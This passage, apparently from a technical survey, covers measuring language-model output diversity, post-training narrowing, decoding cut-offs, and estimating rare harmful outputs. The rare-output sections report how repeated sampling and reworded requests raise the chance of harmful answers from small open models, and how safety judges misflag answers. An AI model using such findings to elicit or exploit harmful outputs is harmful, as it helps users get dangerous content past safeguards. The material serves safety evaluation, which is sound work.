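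*Realized entropy* is the sum of the next-token entropies along one sampled path. It reflects all the tokens the model could have drawn at each step, whereas surprise depends only on the tokens it drew.

In the small model from the first section, "Time" (60%) has six equally likely endings and "A" (40%) has one. Here we assume that each ending is a single token.

| Answer | Probability | Surprise | Realized entropy |
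|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six with "Time" | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.67 + 1.79 = 2.46 |
| The one with "A" | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.67 + 0 = 0.67 |

Both columns average 1.75 nats when weighted by how often each answer occurs. This average is the entropy $H$ of the complete output distribution, and the effective number of answers is 5.7.

### From entropy to a branching factor

For real answers, $e^H$ is astronomically large, and it grows with length. Yang and colleagues convert it into a number per step. A tree with $B$ branches at each of $N$ steps has $B^N$ complete paths. Setting $B^N$ equal to $e^H$ gives the *branching factor*:

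$$B = e^{H/N}$$

The small model's branching factor is $e^{1.75/2}$, or 2.4. The model had two options at the first step and either six or one at the second, and the branching factor averages over these. A model with two equally likely options at each of two steps has a branching factor of 2, and so does a model with four equally likely options at the first step and only one at the second.

Nobody can list every answer to a real prompt, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short answers, they divide the realized entropy by the number of tokens. For longer ones, they use the surprise instead of the realized entropy, which takes much less memory because it needs only the probability of the token drawn at each step. They recommend switching when answers reach a length between 20 and 50 tokens. To get the branching factor, they average these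 per-token values over the 50 answers and take the exponential.

The shortcut works because a drawn token's surprise equals, on average, the next-token entropy at that step. Individual draws deviate from this average, but the deviations are uncorrelated across steps, so they tend to cancel out. As the answer gets longer, the surprise per token approaches the realized entropy per token.

An answer's token probabilities can indicate breadth only if the program drew the tokens at random from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities, including the temperature and any cut-off. Greedy decoding doesn't meet this condition because it always picks the most likely token. Even with random sampling, the result describes only the options at each step of that one answer. An answer beginning with "A", however long, gives no information about how many endings could follow "Time", so the tester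 still needs many answers.

The proof gives no useful guarantee at ordinary lengths. With one of the constants Yang and colleagues suggest, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats with 95% probability would take about eight million tokens. Their measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the spread became small within about 20 tokens, are better support for switching at 20 to 50 tokens.

### Does a small sample underestimate it?

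Yang and colleagues estimated the entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to exam questions with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and the estimate rose with each increase in sample size. They conclude that small samples miss the tail of the distribution, so branching factors are lower bounds.

That conclusion is too strong. The plug-in entropy from the second section is biased because the tester estimates probabilities from counts. Here the model supplies the probabilities, so the average surprise is unbiased at any sample size, as the small tree shows. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) makes the same point about the corresponding estimate of KL divergence, which is unbiased but noisy. An estimate from a small sample can still be too low most of the time. If one answer in a hundred is a long ramble with an enormous surprise,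 most samples of four will miss it, and the few that include it will give estimates that are far too high. Yang and colleagues warn against averaging the surprise of the drawn tokens, but they use that calculation themselves for long answers.

Noise is therefore the more serious problem. Amini and colleagues reduced it considerably by replacing the drawn token's contribution with an exact sum over the vocabulary at each step. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) does the same for entropy and reports very stable estimates from two to four sampled continuations. But the exact sum doesn't always reduce noise. In the small tree, the realized entropies (0.67 and 2.46) are further apart than the surprises (0.92 and 2.30).

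### How much post-training narrows a model

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news, stories and continuing strings of random tokens. Post-training lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and from about 12 to about 1.2 at the beginning of some answers. Post-training had a larger effect than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

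The branching factor also usually fell as an answer got longer, in both base and post-trained models, and even on random strings, which have no topic to settle on. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's own text with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own text, while post-training determines how low the branching factor is and how quickly it falls.

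The size of the gap depends on the decoding settings. At temperature 0.6, on science and mathematics exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a branching factor of 1.35 and its post-trained version had 1.31, because the lower temperature had already removed most of the base model's options. Cut-offs also remove options. Top-p at 0.9 reduces the effective number of words after "Time is a" from 3.1 to 2.7.

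Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, repeated the comparison on newer models, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. They also estimated the total entropy of complete answers. For stories, the two measures disagree:

| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, post-trained | Total entropy, base | Total entropy, post-trained |
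|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Gemma's branching factor fell by three quarters, but its total entropy rose by 29% because the post-trained model wrote longer stories and so generated more tokens. On mathematics, coding and sentence completion, total entropy fell for all three models. Some of the difference on stories also arose because the base models often continued the prompt as a short piece of text instead of carrying out the request.

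Answer length also affects the branching factor within a single model. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens with 1 nat of entropy per token, and the other half have 1,000 tokens with 0.1 nats per token. Yang and colleagues give every answer equal weight, which yields a branching factor of 1.73 in this example. Dividing total entropy by total length gives every token equal weight and yields 1.12. Cheng and colleagues report both versions and recommend the first for open-ended writing and the second for mathematics and code.

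### The part played by supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, often followed by DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues measured both stages in OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate versions. On stories, fine-tuning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42% and DPO reduced it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%, so neither stage always causes the larger reduction.

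Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, isolated the first stage by fine-tuning six models on the same set of instructions and answers. They measured word overlap among outputs with Self-BLEU, where higher scores mean less variety. Overlap rose in eleven of twelve comparisons. For a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, the score rose from 11 to 23 on stories and from 13 to 45 on short instructions. The exception was Qwen3 8B on stories. That model had already been through post-training and kept trying to reason step by step.

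Standard fine-tuning treats the next token in the example as the only right one, even where others would do. Klypa and Cherednichenko tried a training objective that puts less weight on tokens the model already predicts well and more on those to which it assigns too little probability. On stories, the Mistral model trained this way had an overlap of 13, close to the base model's. Its quality score was 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 after standard fine-tuning and 3.9 for the base model. Fine-tuning on the same examples can therefore cause much less narrowing if the objective is different.

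The choice of examples seems to matter as well. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, measuring diversity as the average embedding distance among 16 answers. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Further fine-tuning on answers from a broader range of sources reduced the loss to 38%. The second round started from the already narrowed model, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two datasets. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of the diversity, but the resulting models solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished reasoning model.

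Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% on one of two programming tests. Higher entropy doesn't always help either. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that raising entropy uniformly during fine-tuning did not improve the chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts.

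### Are the narrow paths already in the base model?

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that already exist in the base model, by making openings such as "Sure" more likely. This is close to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before post-training and then only learns which format to use with people.

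In a test of this idea, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early. The base model's branching factor dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on exam questions.

The experiment shows that a base model can write with a low branching factor without any change to its weights. It doesn't show whether the base model then favors the same continuations as a post-trained model. Two models with a branching factor of 1.2 could write completely different text, since the measure counts the open options without recording which they are. The substitution rule also makes a low branching factor more likely, because the smaller model takes over where the base model is most undecided. The branching factor also tends to fall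 as text continues, even without substitution. A better test would also give the base model ordinary human-written openings of the same length, then compare the base and post-trained models' probabilities token by token on the same text.

Other evidence supports part of the idea. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) prompted post-trained models without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average embedding distance among ten completions of a short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Next-token entropy was also higher without a template. Some of the narrowing therefore depends on a cue at the start. But removing the template can reduce accuracy. A small Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned with the template solved 39% of school mathematics problems with it and 24% without it.

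Karouzos and colleagues removed a different cue by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made reasoning models answer directly. Diversity barely changed, so they concluded that the narrowing is in the weights. Both results can be right, since a model may react to a template and also have learned a narrower range of answers.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program has to be to get strong performance out of a model. Post-training made these programs much shorter, as one would expect if the model already had the abilities but they were hard to reach. The paper also cites critics who found that many tasks need a lot of post-training before performance levels off. Openings probably account for some of the narrowing, but the claim that post-training adds little beyond them remains unproven.

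### Wordings, tokenizers and closed models

The branching factor counts every wording as a separate option. An even choice between "Time is a river" and "Time resembles a river" adds 0.69 nats of entropy, as much as an even choice between calling time a river and calling it a thief. Token entropy is still related to differences in meaning. After controlling for length and task, Cheng and colleagues found that embedding distance rose with token entropy in both kinds of model, and about three times as steeply in post-trained ones. But a tester who wants to count ideas still has to group answers by meaning.

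The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also affects the branching factor. Eight equally likely answers give a branching factor of 8 if each is one token long, but 2 if each is three tokens long. Yang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing raw values across model families.

Many commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's for GPT-6 in most settings, do not return the necessary token probabilities. The tester can still collect finished answers and score them with a separate, open base model.

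Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a score of this kind, called Decan. They give the base model the prompt followed by all the answers, and record how surprising each answer is given the ones before it. If the answers repeat an idea, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict. They measure surprise in bits per byte, so the score doesn't depend directly on how a tokenizer divides the text. They average over many random orders of the answers and take the surprise of the last answer, $a_n$.

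Random characters would also stay unpredictable, however many came before. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply by a coherence term $C$, based on the average surprise per byte $\bar h$ of each answer on its own:

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar h}$$

Suppose that each answer has a surprise of 1 bit per byte on its own, so that $C$ is 0.5. If the other answers don't help predict the last one, the score is 0.5. If they reduce its surprise to 0.2 bits per byte, the score is 0.1. Random text with a surprise of 6 bits per byte would score 0.09.

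Khoriaty and colleagues tested Decan on sets of five responses by crowd workers. In part of the data, a worker wrote five different continuations and then paraphrased one of them five times. The branching factor doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of set. With the best possible threshold, Decan separated varied from repetitive sets with 85% accuracy on the task where it did best in the main dataset, compared with 90% for a score based on sentence embeddings. Across all nine tasks, it was 3 to 17 percentage points behind the embedding score. Khoriaty and colleagues chose Decan's formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so these figures may overstate its accuracy.

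The formula was chosen before the stages of OLMo 2 7B were scored. The scoring used ten answers to each of 150 prompts, with all answers to a prompt cut to the same length.

| Stage | Decan score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 |
| After DPO | 0.286 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 |

Fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the decline. Yang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities on a different task and also found that fine-tuning narrowed this model's output distribution more than DPO did.

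Blander writing can also lower the score, even without more repetition. If answers don't help to predict one another, the score is $\bar h \times 2^{-\bar h}$, which can't exceed 0.53. For plain, predictable prose with 0.5 bits per byte, it is only 0.35, even if every answer is about something different. Some of the decline after fine-tuning could come from this effect. The surprise at each position helps to separate the two explanations, because it starts low for bland answers and drops steeply for repetitive ones. In OLMo 2, every later stage had lower surprise than the base model from the second answer onward.

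The coherence term doesn't always work either. In a test with artificial sets, the base model that Khoriaty and colleagues used for scoring gave 0.29 to scrambled answers built from several templates and only 0.19 to coherent answers with several distinct ideas.

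## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 barely affects measures of breadth, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass doesn't separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Testers therefore need other methods to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers, such as dangerous instructions.

Direct sampling takes many draws to detect a rare output. A tester needs about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 event at least once. At a service that receives a million queries a day, each with this risk, the event would occur about 100 times daily. If $n$ draws contain no examples, the tester can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 draws with no examples, the event could therefore still occur about 300 times a day at that service.

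Estimating the probability of a rare output takes far more draws than seeing it once. For an output with probability $p$, the relative standard error of an estimate from $n$ direct draws is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 occurrences of the output, or about a million draws if its probability is 1 in 10,000.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark to five small open models, without trying to trick the models into complying. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. They identified harmful answers using a *judge*, here a small language model trained to score how much an answer helps with a harmful request.

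| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models also depends on the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed. This can happen when one model has a high risk of a harmful answer on a few requests and the other has a low risk on many.

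The right-hand column treats a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as a request with 5,000. To tell them apart, Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer separately for each request.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of draws by sampling from a different model. This *proposal model* is an altered version of the original that gives harmful answers more often. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of answer $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

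$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw $k$ answers from the proposal, weight each harmful one by the ratio of the two probabilities, and average:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers:

| Answer | Original model | Proposal | Weight |
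|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

A hundred draws from the proposal will include about 20 harmful answers. Their weights of 0.0005 each add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 draws gives the correct probability, 0.0001. The relative standard error is 20%, and matching it with direct sampling would take about 250,000 draws.

This example is too easy, because the tester could read the probability of a single harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. A real event can cover a vast number of wordings, and the proposal may raise the probability of some more than others. Suppose two answers, A and B, are harmful, and each has probability 0.00005 under the original model. The proposal gives A with probability 0.2 but B with probability only 0.0001, so A has a weight of 0.00025 and B a weight of 0.5. About 99% of batches of 100 draws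 will miss B, and their estimates will average 0.00005, half the true value. A batch that includes B once will give an estimate about 50 times too high. The estimate is still right on average, but its relative standard error is now 500%.

If the proposal never produced B, the estimate would settle at half the true value, however many draws the tester made. The proposal must therefore give some probability to every harmful answer the original model can produce, a requirement statisticians call the support condition. Language models meet this condition unless the tester samples the proposal with a cut-off such as top-p. A proposal that meets the condition can still be nearly useless, as the example of answer B shows.

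Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the proposal produces the event with probability $r$, the relative variance of an estimate from $N$ draws is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal distorts the relative frequencies of the different ways the event can happen. It is zero in the two-answer example and about 500 with answers A and B. Altering the model more strongly usually raises $r$, but can also raise $\chi^2$. Long answers make this distortion worse, because an answer's weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the proposal makes every token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the original does, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

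### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal for each model, and drew 1,000 answers to every request. For most requests, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct draws. Their tests also covered flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions. Across all the tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They report that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

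The comparison is least reliable for very rare outputs, where the method would be most useful. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 direct draws, and a single occurrence is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

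To check estimates for much rarer events, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on events with independently estimated probabilities, such as the appearance of a particular token. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their altered models were on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation needed to build them. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the reference value. Estimates this accurate are useful for finding the order of magnitude of a risk, but not for comparing two similar models.

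In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly change an answer at random, favoring changes that bring it closer to the event. This method uses neither direct sampling nor a proposal model. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found no examples.

Another option keeps the original model and changes where the sampling effort goes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel, give them equal weights, and pause periodically. At each pause, they copy partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the event and divide the weight among the copies. They also drop some of the other partial answers and pass their weight to the rest. The total weight stays the same, so the final weight of the harmful answers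 is an unbiased estimate of their probability.

On three requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 draws per run, the average of five runs was off by 14% to 26%. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129% in the same test. But the events weren't very rare, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The average of five direct samples of the same size would typically have been off by about 8%, 7% and 27%, so neither method clearly beat plain sampling. On two of the three requests, the altered model also gave harmful answers less often than the original, which suggests that the proposal was badly chosen.

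Copying partial answers has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. In a test on toxic stories, Liu and colleagues reused their saved answers after lowering the threshold for toxicity. At the lowest threshold, their estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from two methods whose proposals were built for the old threshold were off by about 60%.

### Rewording the request

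A precise estimate for one request may not hold when the next person words the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful paraphrase raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

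The very low estimates need caution because a proposal that misses some harmful wordings usually underestimates the probability. But direct sampling confirmed the effect. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 draws for 11% of the original wordings and for 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates.

Risk estimates for many wordings can be combined to forecast the risk from new queries. If a share $F$ of queries have a risk below some threshold, the probability that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1-F^n$. With $F$ at 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred queries exceeds the threshold. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. Because they split the paraphrases at random, most requests would have had wordings in both groups.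 The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests better than for new requests.

### Rare inputs

Harmful answers can also be rare because few requests trigger them. If a model always gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000 and never to the rest, repeating a request makes no difference, and the tester has to find a request that triggers the harmful answer.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable next token, a task they call *low probability estimation*. They always take the most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the input. They used models with one, two and four layers, eight artificial input distributions, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They computed reference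 values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Importance sampling searches for inputs that favor a rare token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's activations and estimates how often they would produce the token. One version splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns $n$ states into $n^2$. It can estimate the token's probability without finding an input that triggers it, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

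Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply *multilevel splitting* to the same problem. They score each internal state by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest competitor, and set a series of rising thresholds $L_1, \dots, L_K$, the last of which is the event itself. The probability is then a product of much larger ones:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1) \times \prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

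The program splits a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At every step, it discards the states below that step's threshold, copies the survivors and randomly changes the copies while keeping them above the threshold. If the samples at each step were independent, 1,000 per step would give a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need over 18 million draws to match that. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger. The changed states may also not correspond to any real text.

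The best estimator depends on how much each kind of error matters. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's output using known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates. When both errors were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting did better than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are also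 uncertain, since 4.3 billion draws contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

Multilevel splitting can also work on models that return only finished answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often artificial 40-token prompts lead to outputs of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. In tests on open models, generating the prompts differently changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading such figures as rates in actual use.

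Real conversations are a better guide to those rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had unreleased OpenAI models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Their forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, compared with 35.2 after release. They set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior at about 3 in 100,000, which is too high to catch much rarer events. The same automatic grader labeled the replies before and after release, so a systematic error in its labels could affect both rates and go unnoticed.

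### When the judge makes more errors than the model

If a judge flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones, it flags answers at an overall rate of

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The judge will flag about 11 answers in 10,000, which is eleven times the true rate, and 92% of those flags will be wrong. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in this estimate but does not correct the error caused by the judge.

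Counting requests with at least one flagged answer is especially sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 draws each. Angell and colleagues' judge flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, so its false positive rate there was at most about 1 in 50,000 if errors were spread evenly over requests. The rate could have been higher for Llama 3.1 8B, since a judge's accuracy can vary from model to model.

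Importance sampling can magnify these errors. In the two-answer example, a harmless answer has a weight of 1.25 and a harmful one has a weight of 0.0005, so one harmless answer misclassified as harmful counts as much as 2,500 harmful answers. In a batch of 100 draws, that one error would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.0126.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares automatic evaluators with human labels on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. People judged 48 of these responses to be successful attacks.

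| Evaluator | Successes found, out of 48 | False positives | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6% of responses, close to the 4.6% that humans flagged, but most of its flags were wrong. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge works. The HarmBench classifier had the fewest false positives, but it still wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless responses. At that rate, false positives would outnumber real cases of a 1-in-10,000 event by at least 60 to 1. The ratio may be lower in ordinary use, because judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on responses to attacks.

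In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labelers found that many answers the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful were harmless. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request and multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. The precision has to be measured on the same model and kind of request, because it varies with both.

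Rare events often produce few enough flagged answers that people can read them all. With importance sampling, they should start with the answers that have the largest weights, since one mistake there can determine the whole estimate. To find harmful answers that the judge missed, they also need to check a sample of the unflagged answers, preferably from the proposal model, where harmful answers are more common.

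## Why raising the temperature does not restore valid variety

When a model keeps giving the same few answers, people often try raising the temperature first. This makes the answers more varied, but many of the new ones are off topic, ungrammatical or wrong. Cut-offs such as top-p can remove some of these, but they usually remove some good answers too.

### One distribution under four rules

Suppose a user asks for a metaphor and the model has produced "Time is a". The next word is "river" with probability 0.60, "thief" with 0.20, "concept" with 0.08, "weaver" with 0.06 and "loan" with 0.03. Thirty other words, none of which makes sense here, have probability 0.001 each. "Time is a concept" is a literal statement, so only four of the 35 words lead to a metaphor.

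Temperature 2 halves every logit, which has the same effect as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. Each of the thirty nonsense words rises from 0.1% to only 1.1%, but their total rises from 3% to 33%.

At temperature 2, top-k with $k=3$ keeps "river", "thief" and "concept". Top-p at 0.9 needs 26 words to pass its threshold, 21 of them nonsense. *Min-p*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, sets a threshold relative to the most probable token. It keeps every token $v$ for which

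$$p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability at that step and the user chooses $p_{\text{base}}$. With $p_{\text{base}}$ at 0.1, the threshold here is 0.027, so five words remain.

| Setting | river | thief | concept | weaver | loan | 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
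| Temperature 2, top-k 3 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |

The min-p threshold rises with the probability of the most likely token. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Temperature 3 lowers this to 34.4%. Top-p still allows "water" and "a", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

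The order in which a program applies temperature and top-p also matters. In the metaphor example, applying top-p first would keep four words instead of 26. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Hugging Face library they had used for their first human study cut words before applying the temperature, while another program, vLLM, did the reverse. A report of "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the software or the order.

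### Scoring validity and diversity together

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, define two scores for an output distribution. If $V$ is the set of valid answers to a prompt $x$, *validity* is the total probability of those answers:

$$\mathrm{Val}(p) = \sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid x)$$

Diversity here is the effective number of valid answers divided by the number possible:

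$$\mathrm{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution after discarding invalid answers and rescaling. Both scores run from 0 to 1. If we treat each word in the example as a complete answer, the settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Temperature 2, top-k 3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
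| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Min-p looks much better than top-k here only because 3 was a bad choice of $k$. With $k=5$, top-k would keep the same five words and get the same scores.

The diversity score assumes all valid answers are equally desirable. This is reasonable for random digits but debatable for metaphors, where "loan" need not be as common as "river". The score also requires knowing how many valid answers exist, which is impossible for most open-ended requests.

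### When invalid tokens outrank valid ones

In the example, the invalid token "concept" is more probable than the metaphors "weaver" and "loan". A cut-off that removes "concept" must also remove both metaphors, which raises validity to 1 but leaves diversity at 0.48. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a distribution *order calibrated* if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. This differs from confidence calibration, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

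The study covered 14 models. To find out where valid tokens rank, it took partly written answers to NoveltyBench prompts and forced the model to continue with each candidate token in turn. The model completed each answer greedily, and a Qwen model judged the result. A token counted as valid if the answer passed a threshold of 9 out of 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. In one test, the story began with "In". The token at rank 35,007, "Darth", led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, and that story scored 10. The token at rank 208 led to an answer that opened with "Ineeded to write a story" and scored 7.

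For a cut-off on such a list, *precision* is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. As the cut-off moved down the list, precision fell sharply near the top while recall rose only slowly. The trade-off worsened over three successive tokens. It eased slightly in larger models, but at a precision of 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

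The judge's errors probably exaggerate the mixing. The judge agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 texts, so even a perfectly ordered list would look somewhat mixed. The threshold was also strict. A story that opened "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8 and counted as invalid. Using ten sampled completions instead of the greedy one barely changed the curves.

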